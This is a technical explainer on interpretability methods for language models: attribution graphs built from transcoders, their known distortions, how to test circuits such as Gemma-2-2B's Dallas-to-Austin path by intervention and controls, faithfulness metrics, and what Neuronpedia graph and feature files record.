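With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature's value on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the output is correct. If the second entry of $p$ is lowered to 0.5, the real layer's first three outputs become 1, 0.5 and 1. But the feature's value drops to 0.5, which lowers all three outputs to 0.5 unless other features compensate. A graph for $p$ would show the second entry contributing to the first output, a connection that doesn't exist in the layer.

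In language, the equivalent of $p$ is a text that occurs many times in the transcoder's training data, such as a licence or a website's cookie notice. So a feature for the whole MIT licence could exist because the model memorised the licence, because the transcoder did, or because both did.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the real layer at $p$, only each entry's effect on its own output is non-zero. The memorised feature adds effects between entries, so Olah penalised the difference between the two tables during training:

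$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing the full tables would take too much compute for a real model, but using random directions gives an estimate with little compute. The penalty removed the memorised feature and left the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects an exact match to be undesirable in a language model, because superposition adds many small effects that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

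### Broken geometry

Transcoders can also hide how a model's answers relate to one another. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because their training preserves information but not shape. Their example is addition. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task contain lookup features, each for a particular combination of inputs.

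In a simplified example, last digits can be added by rotating around a circle or by using a lookup table. The ten digits sit around the circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 6 and 9 means turning 216 degrees and then 324. The total of 540 degrees is one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. The same rule works for every pair of digits. A lookup table needs up to 100 entries, one of which links 6 and 9 to 5. A graph for 36 + 59 would show that entry and give the right answer, but it would not reveal a rule that also covers 7 and 9.

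Such a graph may not be wrong. Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity and points out that many separate features can accurately approximate a continuous shape. The graph is then true but much harder to learn from than it should be. But if the model has no separate mechanism for 6 and 9, it is false to claim that the model looks up this pair.

Neurons offer some evidence because they exist whether or not anyone trains a transcoder. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every last digit of the sum, they found neurons whose contribution to the answer separated sums ending in that digit from the rest (AUROC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 for the reverse pattern). As a control, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. Results were close to chance for divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3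 and 7. They found one neuron that tracks whether the sum is odd and one that tracks whether it is divisible by 5.

Features for single last digits are therefore not just a product of transcoder training. But these neurons respond to the sum rather than to particular pairs of inputs, and a model that used a circle could have them too, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

A study of GPT-2 by Goodfire raises a similar doubt. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. One feature in the CLT graph is active only when the year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. Other features promote large numbers whatever the year, and one promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help. An earlier study by Hanna and co-authors described the mechanism differently. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the new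 features are probably narrow because of how sparse transcoders are trained.

### One prompt at a time

In programming, an execution trace is a record of the steps a program took on one input. Lindsey and colleagues use the term for attribution graphs. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. It also explains why the model gave one answer but not why it avoided another, much as a trace omits the branches the program didn't take.

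The obvious remedy is to make many graphs and see which features recur. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, did this for chat assistants that remember facts between conversations. Such an assistant extracts facts (write), decides whether to add, update, delete or keep them (manage), and answers questions from them (read). For each operation, the researchers made 200 graphs in each of several models and kept the 50 to 200 features that recurred. They then tested the ten most important features on the 30% of examples they had set aside.

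A single graph could not have supported either of two findings about the Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, switching off the ten "manage" features changed the probability of the model's answer by 26 percentage points more than switching off random features in the same layers. The "write" and "read" features had no detectable effect at that size, though both did in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a group of late "write" features appeared in 45 of 60 held-out graphs.

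Recurrence can also mislead. Every prompt for an operation ended with the same formatting, which can itself make a feature recur. In the smallest model, the "read" features fired only on formatting tokens. The researchers also traced only examples that the model got right, so the circuits may not describe its mistakes. Using only ten features made some circuits look weaker than they were. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra effect of the "write" features rose from 22 to 36 points when the researchers switched off 100 of them instead of ten.

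Mao and colleagues state that their method holds attention fixed, so "no detectable effect" means none within the MLP part of the computation. More graphs made this way would still miss any effect that works by changing attention.

### Attention taken as given

A graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recall in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this makes the graph useless for many prompts. In one of their examples, a text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model found that word among the others, which is the interesting question.

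Attention also carries a large part of the computation in ordinary text. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues identified the layer 0 neuron that contributes most to each word Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predicts. More than half the time, that neuron was active at an earlier position, so its effect had to travel through attention.

To explain an attention pattern, Kamath and colleagues start from the attention score, which determines how strongly a head at one position (the query) attends to another (the key). The score is a product of the two residual stream vectors with a matrix in between. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

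$$h_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left( v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j \right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention score.

The method also has to determine which attention heads carried an edge. There are too many possible routes between transcoder features several layers apart. If a layer has eight heads, information can pass through any of them or bypass them all, so five such layers allow $9^5$, or about 59,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAE features in the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The drawback is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the graphs may be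 more specific to one prompt.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model named other aunts.

An ordinary graph can miss the role of attention heads in deciding an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that decide the answer get strong input from fairly similar features at the word "banana", and the differences between these inputs don't explain the different answers. But one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The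 same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computes the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

Even this method explains only a head's attention scores, not its final attention pattern. The head turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, so a position's share also depends on the scores of other positions. If two positions have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 4, the first position gets 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find these competing effects, and they leave the role of word order for later work. In a multiple-choice example, they found that heads attend to features for "correct answer", but error nodes prevented them from tracing how the model determined which answer was correct.

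Other tools for attention have followed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a different method for splitting attention scores into features, which also gives the unexplained part of each score. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that is roughly a feature dashboard for attention heads.

Neuronpedia's remedy is the OpenMOSS graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which replace attention as well as the MLPs with sparse features. OpenMOSS therefore calls this a complete replacement model. According to Lin and colleagues, clicking a triangular attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. The attention features also have their own dashboards. In the site's example, the Dallas prompt, a user can investigate why "is" attended to "Dallas". But the attention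 features also come from a trained approximation, so they need the same scrutiny as transcoder features. A finding in Qwen3-1.7B also doesn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B.

### Circuits made of neurons

One alternative to trained features, which may skip steps or memorise texts, is to trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, as Arora and colleagues do. Their method freezes attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values for one input. It then multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient, which takes one backward pass.

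The MLPs in Llama models multiply two functions of the same input. For a product such as $x \cdot x$, input times gradient is $2x^2$, twice the true value, so the method halves the gradient at these multiplications. The researchers use the frozen model only to find the neurons, and test the resulting circuits in the original model.

For the Dallas question, they steered each of their six groups of neurons. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 had a consistent role across 50 questions about different cities, and changing its value alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of them. This is unusually broad support for a circuit proposed from a graph of one prompt.

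Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, so they haven't shown that neuron circuits are as compact as the graphs on Neuronpedia. They note that Ameisen and colleagues never tried the same tracing method on neurons, except for neurons selected by activation. Neuron circuits are also hard to read. On the verb benchmark, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. The researchers removed 12 neurons by hand because those neurons were active on everything, and the automatic labels often don't describe a neuron's role. For example, one neuron tracks sums ending in 7, but its label is about years in texts on US presidents and history.

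Building the graph from neurons instead of transcoder features removes the risk that a transcoder adds or omits steps in the model's computation. But a neuron graph still describes one prompt at a time and takes the attention pattern as given.

### Which check to use

The table lists a warning sign and a check for each problem. None of the signs is proof, and a graph can have a problem without showing its sign.

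| Problem | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | Nearly all influence comes from features in the first layers | Make the graph with both a CLT and PLTs, and look for middle-layer features that appear in only one |
| Memorised example | One feature stands for a whole stock phrase | Change one word of the phrase, and compare the model's response with the feature's |
| Broken geometry | Many narrow features for neighbouring numbers, dates or places | Run the full range of values and plot the activations together |
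| One prompt | The claim is about a task but the evidence is one graph | Trace dozens of varied prompts, set some aside, and report how often each step recurs |
| Missing attention | A word leads straight to its own copy in the output, or two prompts with different answers have similar graphs | Use a graph with attention features, or split the attention scores into feature pairs |

Comparing two transcoder types is the easiest of these checks, since Neuronpedia offers both for Gemma-2-2B. A step that appears in both graphs doesn't depend on which type was used. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both types are trained for sparsity and both graphs freeze attention. If a step appears in only one graph, the comparison can't show which graph is right. The researchers who found the skipped steps recommend breaking the connection between the two layers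 in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the model only keeps strengthening one feature, but fail if the later layer uses what the earlier one computed.

The Texas step in Gemma-2-2B passes the comparison between PLT and CLT graphs. Texas features appear in the graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, which almost certainly uses PLTs, and in Birardi and Paulo's CLT graph. Texas neurons also appear in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is harder to interpret. In a CLT graph, it could reflect a real shortcut in the model, or the CLT could have skipped a Texas step.

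## Testing a circuit by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change features while the original model runs and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. For example, if the Dallas circuit is right, replacing the "Texas" features with features for another state should make the model output that state's capital.

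### How to run an intervention

In circuit-tracer, each intervention specifies a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. Hanna and colleagues give the example (8, 3, 3829, 5.0), which sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The library returns the new logits and feature activations, so a researcher can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The library can also keep an intervention in place while the model generates longer text, and it can intervene on prompts that have no graph.

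For a per-layer transcoder, the software runs the model's own MLP and adds

$$\Delta = W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$$

to its output, where $z$ holds the original feature values and $z'$ the changed ones. Because the software adds only the difference, whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce stays in the MLP's output.

On Neuronpedia's graph page, a user can steer a single node or a whole group. Lin explains that a user can also steer a feature that isn't in the graph by searching for it, choosing a token position and setting a strength. Lin recommends picking features from later layers. At first, steering worked for Gemma-2-2B but not for Qwen3-4B.

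### Constrained, iterative and direct-effects patching

Patching means replacing activations with chosen values during a run. Circuit-tracer offers three patching modes, which differ in how much of the model the change can affect.

- Direct-effects patching holds all other features at their original values, so only the changed feature's direct effect reaches the output.
- Constrained patching calculates the changed MLP outputs once and holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers. Layers after the range respond normally.
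- Iterative patching, the default, recalculates the features layer by layer, so features inside the range respond too.

Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 2 feeds a "say Austin" feature with activation 3. The logit for "Austin" gets 1 directly from "Texas" and 3 from "say Austin", for a total of 4. A researcher then sets "Texas" to 0, which would normally switch off "say Austin" too.

| Mode | "Say Austin" feature's contribution | "Austin" logit |
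|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 4 |
| Direct effects | 3 | 3 |
| Constrained, range ends before "say Austin" | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained, range includes "say Austin" | 3 | 3 |
| Iterative | 0 | 0 |

The same change lowers the logit by 1 or by 4 depending on the intervention settings, so researchers must report the mode and, for constrained patching, the range.

The range is fixed because of cross-layer features. Suppose a feature writes 1 to layer 2 and 1 to layer 3, but in the real model layer 3 writes its 1 only because layer 2 did. If a researcher doubles the feature by adding 1 at both layers, layer 3 also responds to the change in layer 2, so its output rises by 2 instead of 1. Constrained patching avoids this double counting. Iterative patching captures more knock-on effects, but its errors accumulate because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

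When attention is also frozen, some results of constrained patching are bound to agree with the graph. Birardi and Paulo point out that some direct effects are then "forced by construction", so they let attention change in their own experiments. If a researcher suppresses a "Dallas" feature and the "Texas" feature one edge away weakens, this may only repeat the calculation that produced the edge. The effects beyond that first edge are the real test of the graph.

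### The Dallas test

Hanna and colleagues made one graph for the Dallas prompt and another for the same prompt with Oakland, a city in California. They found a group of Texas features in the first and a group of California features in the second. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features at the word "Dallas" by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

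| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| "Sacramento" | Not in the top five (at most 3.6%) | 30.3% |
| "San" | Not in the top five (at most 3.6%) | 11.2% |
| "not" | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| "the" | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Before the intervention, "Austin" led "Sacramento" by at least $\ln(0.441/0.036) = 2.5$. Afterwards, "Sacramento" led by $\ln(0.303/0.087) = 1.2$, a change of at least 3.7. The probability of "not" stayed the same, which suggests that the intervention didn't simply damage the model's predictions. The rise of "San" is harder to interpret. It could be the start of San Francisco or San Diego, in which case some of the added probability went to Californian cities in general and not to the capital.

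The test supports the claim that information about the state, at the word "Dallas", affects which capital the model names. It is weaker evidence about the steps in between, because layers 16 to 21 were held fixed and only the MLPs in the last four layers could respond. The test therefore largely bypassed any feature in the held layers that combines "Texas" with "capital".

Anyone repeating the test also has to work out which prompt the researchers used and which features they multiplied. The paper describes the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading above the probabilities is "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The researchers' public Dallas graph apparently uses per-layer transcoders, not the cross-layer one named in the paper, so its pinned features are probably not the ones they multiplied.

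Because the test made two changes at once, it can't show whether "Sacramento" needed both. Lin demonstrates separate changes on the same graph:

| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

The first result is the most informative because the hypothesis predicts the exact answer. Without the "capital" step, the model should name the state. The second result fits more loosely, since the hypothesis predicts a capital other than Austin, but nothing in the circuit explains why the model chose New York's. The third shows that the model can use a state feature to choose a capital, but not that it relies on its Texas features without intervention.

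Lin calls the two suppression results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof. That seems fair for the claim that state and capital information both matter, though the demonstrations include no failed attempts or comparisons.

### Changing the language from Spanish to English

Hanna and colleagues' second case tests whether a model stores an answer separately from the language it answers in. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), Gemma-2-2B continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph for this prompt has one set of features for basketball and sport and another for Spanish. Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the start marker, and held them there while the model wrote. The model then continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

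The text switched to English and stayed on basketball, as expected if the model has separate features for topic and language. But Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have affected more than the language, and one sampled continuation is not enough to tell. The link to the graph lists 13 features in the group, all active at the last word, under the name "Spanish / non-English text", which is broader than the claim. Testing whether the features are specific to Spanish would require suppressing them on a French prompt.

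### What a changed answer leaves open

Both cases use values that never occur naturally. A transcoder feature can't go below zero, so no text could produce −4 times an activation. Researchers use such values because setting a feature to zero often has little effect, probably because the transcoder captures only part of the relevant information. Suppose the model's total signal for Texas is 10, and the chosen features carry 4 of it. Setting them to zero leaves 6. Multiplying them by −1.5 cancels the signal exactly, and multiplying them by −4 makes it −10, so later layers receive the opposite of a Texas signal rather than no signal.

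The strength may also have been chosen because it worked. Birardi and Paulo's experiments show how much such choices can matter. They tried to change the answer for each US state to the capital of every other state, a total of 2,450 swaps. By default, they used the city, state and capital feature groups together, multiplying the original state's features by −2 and the new state's by 20. They then tried every combination of the three groups and searched for a better strength whenever a swap failed.

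| Procedure | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| All three groups, default strength | 31.4% |
| All three groups, with a search for strength | 43.1% |
| Best of seven combinations for each swap, default strength | 69.8% |
| Best of seven combinations, with a search for strength | 72.8% |

Every row uses the same features, but choosing the best result for each swap more than doubles the success rate. A single published success could come from any of these procedures. Stronger steering didn't always help. Most of the successful strengths were near 2.4 or 6.9, and raising the strength to 50, 100 or 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes. For one swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, the model produced the right capital at strength 5 and a fragment of code at strength 20.

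An intervention can also change the answer by a route that isn't in the graph. A cross-layer feature that skips a step writes that step's result directly, so steering it can change the answer even if the model normally computes the step elsewhere. In the Dallas test, "Austin" kept a probability of 8.7%, which could come from the shortcut from Dallas to Austin or from Texas features that the researchers didn't include.

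Backup behaviour can hide an important step. Suppose a second Texas feature becomes active only when the first is off. Switching off the first then barely changes the answer, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use that feature. The activations that circuit-tracer returns would show the second feature becoming active, and switching off both would show their combined effect on the answer.

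Finally, unrelated features might do the same. Birardi and Paulo found that in three of their four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. A fall in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence by itself. Random features very rarely produced the intended new answer, so swaps are a much better test than suppression alone.

### Controls

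The comparison features should resemble the tested ones in everything except their meaning. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo drew random sets with the same number of features in the same layers, excluding features from any group related to the question. They also tested the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups. They searched over intervention strengths for every method.

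| Questions | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The gap between the labelled groups and the other features is convincing for capitals and books. For company founders, searching for an intervention strength raised the success rate of random features from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the random sets need the same search as the labelled ones. For painters, the most influential features succeeded over a third as often as the labelled groups, so the labels add much less there.

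The number of random sets matters too. If none of three random sets changes the answer, the true share of random sets that would change it could still be as high as 63% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If none of 60 sets changes it, the limit is 5%.

A researcher should choose the intervention strengths in advance and report the results for all of them. For the Dallas claim, this might mean multiplying the Texas features by 0, −1, −2 and −4, and doing the same to an equal number of random features. If the effect appears only at −4, the researcher should state that in the claim. To find the best strength, the researcher can use prompts about ten states, then test that strength on prompts about the others. The held-out prompts should also include different wordings and some unrelated questions, on which suppressing the Texas features should change very little.

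The prediction should be specific enough to fail. Almost any damage to the model could confirm "the answer will change", so a better prediction is "the most likely next token will be Sacramento". Defining success in detail also helps. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if the new answer's first token appeared anywhere in the continuation. By this rule, a swap from Seurat to Monet succeeded although the probability of "Claude" never rose much above 6%. A swap from Utah to Iowa failed because the right capital never appeared in the continuation, even though it had the highest logit at one point.

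A failed prediction can show what is wrong with a label. When Birardi and Paulo changed the "company" features to make the model name the founder of Oculus instead of the founder of Microsoft, its output moved towards "Rift", an Oculus product. They concluded that these features represent the product's identity more than the company.

### Testing whether a model plans its rhymes

Claims about planning show why one successful intervention may support only half of a circuit claim. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found "rabbit" features that affected both the last word and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into two conditions. A model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of the word that

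1. causes the model to produce the word later (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning).

Reading the future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan, even though its later outputs are easy to predict from its activations. Meeting the first condition alone isn't enough either. A model might represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model didn't choose that word to lead up to "Austin".

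Hanna and Ameisen first tested a simple case in five Qwen3 models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. Its graph had "accountant" planning features that fed "say an" features. Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. Boosting the same number of random active features didn't help.

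The "accountant" features could instead promote "an" directly, without any planning step. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with direct-effects patching, which kept the "say an" features from responding. Suppressing the "accountant" features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Much of the effect therefore passes through the intermediate features, as the graph implies.

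For rhymes, they used 985 first lines of couplets and looked for features that represent a rhyming sound at the end of the line. They multiplied these features by −3, added the rhyme features of another couplet at 7 times their original value, and let the model write the second line. They found both strengths by hand. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time without steering and rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time when steered, which meets the first condition.

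To test whether the model had planned backward, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines. If it had, the steered lines should make the new rhyme more likely. But when they steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it was equally likely to produce it after either kind of line. When they didn't steer it again, the model returned to the original rhyme after about 60% of the steered lines. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't lead up to the new rhyme.

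Choosing the strengths by hand may have made the forward result look stronger, but it is less likely to explain the missing backward effect. Their search for rhyme features also missed many, so they could have missed a weak effect. They did find a few features for short-range planning, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night".

*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. It also requires both forward and backward planning, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two studies use different measures, so a claim that a model "plans" should name the condition and the test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between decoding a rhyme from the model's activations and showing that those activations cause it. It calls a position "planning-compatible" if the rhyme is much easier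 to decode there than at other positions, and a "causally active planning site" only if swapping in the activations from a text with another rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme.

### Scores for a whole circuit

The interventions so far change the features in a circuit. To calculate a faithfulness score, researchers instead keep the circuit and ablate everything else by replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that these scores depend heavily on the method of replacement.

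Miller and colleagues' main example is a GPT-2 circuit for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary". The score is the share of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The researchers who discovered the circuit reported 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead of whole components, which is a better fit because the circuit is defined by edges, the median was well over 100%. Some other methods gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability.

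The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives $(3+1)/(4+0.5) = 89\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 138\%$. The second method gave much higher scores on the real circuit too. An average can also hide large variation between prompts, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

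The choice of replacement value can also determine which parts belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer built to run a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. When they replaced its activations with zeros, the program failed, so the connection counted as part of the circuit. Activations from another input carried the same positions, so using those instead changed nothing and the connection was left out.

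A test of the Dallas circuit would face the same choice. In 50 prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing some city, the "capital" features probably have similar values. Replacing them with their average would then change little, and a circuit without the "capital" step could still score well. Replacing them with zero would probably show that the model depends on them. Both results would be correct, but using the average tests only how the model selects the right capital, while using zero also tests how it determines that the question is about capitals.

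Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. They also advise reporting the worst cases along with the average. For a circuit found on a single prompt, the spread over other prompts is likely to be more informative than the average.

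## What a shared link and graph file record

Other researchers can check a circuit claim only against what its authors publish. For an attribution graph, this is often a Neuronpedia link, which opens a graph file stored on the site. The link and file together preserve the prompt, nodes, edges and the analyst's diagram. Neither has a standard place for intervention results, random-feature comparisons or the other prompts the authors tried, so readers have to look for these in the paper.

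### The graph file

Neuronpedia accepts graphs made with any software if the file follows its schema, which lists the required and optional fields. The schema is in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, next to a tool that checks files against it. The schema was at version 1.0.0 in July 2026. It has probably not changed since, because in October the graph tool's last update was still listed in Neuronpedia's menu as April.

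| Information | Status in the graph file |
|---|---|
| Name of the graph, model, prompt and its tokens | Required |
| Each node's layer, position, feature number, type and label | Required |
| Each edge's source, target and weight | Required |
| Pinned nodes and groups | Optional |
| Transcoders | Optional |
| Name and version of the software that made the graph | Optional |
| Generation and pruning settings | Optional |
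| Each node's influence and activation | Optional |
| Replacement and completeness scores | No field |
| Intervention results | No field |
| Other prompts tried, and comparisons with random features | No field |

A file can pass the check without naming its transcoders. According to its description, the required field "scan" indicates both the model and the transcoders, but Neuronpedia uses it only to identify the model. Since circuit-tracer offers three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a reader can't tell from the entry "gemma-2-2b" which features the numbers in the file refer to. Authors can identify the set in two optional fields, one for its name on Neuronpedia and one for web addresses.

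The check covers only the format. A file with a name, a model, a prompt and empty lists of nodes and edges would pass, because the schema sets no minimum length for the lists. Every node must have a label, in a field named "clerp", but the label can be blank. No field records whether a person or a language model wrote it. The field for a feature node's type accepts any text, and the schema's only example is "cross layer transcoder". An author who copied that example for per-layer features would mislabel them and still get a valid file.

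Readers can calculate the missing scores for the pruned graph from its edge weights, but not for the full graph, because the file leaves out whatever pruning removed. Authors can make the full graph available by publishing the raw file that circuit-tracer saves before pruning. Otherwise, readers have to rely on scores reported in the text. For example, the forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two circuits about capitals. These scores are for selected subgraphs, so readers can't compare them directly with scores for full graphs.

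Readers can't recover intervention results from the graph file, and the edge weights are a poor substitute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*, Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) made a graph for "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", which the model completes with "Germany". They then suppressed nine features from the graph's strongest paths, one at a time. Only one suppression changed the answer. Suppressing the feature with the largest edge weight, 198, left the answer unchanged. Someone with only the graph file might well take that feature for the most important step.

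Neuronpedia's steering tool produces a good record of an intervention, but it is separate from the graph. According to the graph server's documentation, a steering request lists each feature's layer, number, position and change in value, and whether attention is frozen. The server returns the normal and steered texts with the most likely tokens. The request itself is worth publishing because a description of it can be inconsistent with it. In the documentation's own example, the explanation gives position 7 for the suppression of a French feature, but the request gives position 6.

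Authors can also add their own fields to a graph file. The schema explicitly allows this in the two settings sections and doesn't forbid it elsewhere. A research group could include its scores, its intervention results and a list of every prompt it tried. But other people's software won't recognise these fields unless researchers agree on names and definitions. "Completeness", for instance, already refers to two different quantities in interpretability research.

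### The feature file

A graph's nodes need dashboards, so if Neuronpedia has none for the transcoders, authors can supply a file for each feature. Each file must contain the feature's number and text examples sorted by activation range, with the activation of every token. It can also list the words the feature promotes and suppresses, but without values. A reader of such files couldn't see that the top promoted word has a value of 0.91 for the "cities" feature ("Nairobi") and 2.33 for the Gemma-2-9B-IT Dallas feature ("Dallas").

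The format has no field for the dataset, the number of passages, the feature's density or its label. Each activation range has a name, but authors don't have to give its limits or explain how they chose the examples. A reader might therefore not know whether the ranges are quantiles or intervals of equal width.

The dataset matters because the same feature can look clear in one collection of text and meaningless in another. Lin and colleagues report that this happened when Neuronpedia made dashboards for a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. Ordinary Python datasets contained comments, names and other words that the model had never learned, and the top examples were uninterpretable. After they removed or replaced those words, the dashboards became easier to interpret. Both versions would be valid feature files, and a reader could not tell from the required fields which one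 they had.

Patel and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features. Neuronpedia had no dashboards for the neurons, so they collected examples themselves. To make the comparison fair, they used the same text collection, number of tokens and passage length that were used for Gemma Scope's dashboards. They could do this because Neuronpedia's own pages usually give these details. Authors who host their own feature files should publish the same details alongside them.

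A graph file that uses Neuronpedia's dashboards has to combine the layer and feature number into a single number. For layer $\ell$ and feature $f$, the instructions give the formula

$$n = \frac{(\ell + f)(\ell + f + 1)}{2} + f$$

Feature 5943 of layer 21 becomes 17,793,573, and no other pair of layer and feature numbers gives that result. If an author forgets this conversion, the viewer may open the wrong dashboard. For example, the plain number 5969 decodes to feature 83 of layer 25. That feature exists in Gemma-2-2B, so the mistake might not be obvious, but a reader can catch it by checking whether the dashboard's layer matches the node's.

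### The link

Hanna and colleagues write that a link in the circuit-tracer interface contains all the information about a circuit. That is true of the analyst's choices, as the parts of their Dallas link show:

| Part of the link | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| slug | gemma-fact-dallas-austin | Which stored graph to open |
| pruningThreshold | 0.6 | How much influence the visible nodes keep |
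| densityThreshold | 1 | Presumably hides features that fire more often than this (at 1, none) |
| pinnedIds | 26 nodes, such as 21_5943_10 | Layer 21, feature 5943, position 10 |
| supernodes | 5 groups | The name and members of each group |

The graph file contains the edges, the prompt and the activations. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, these files can exceed 100 MB, so the site stores them separately and the viewer downloads one whenever someone opens a graph. If the file disappeared, the link would still list the features the analyst chose, but not how strongly they were connected.

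The labels can change even if the link and the graph stay the same. In June 2025, Lin replaced the default labels for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B's per-layer transcoders. Those layers contain 11 of the 22 pinned features in the Dallas link. For example, the default label of feature 21:5943 probably changed from a description of a mixture to "cities". Neuronpedia's *fall update* lists another refresh of Gemma Scope's labels. Users can also request new labels at any time.

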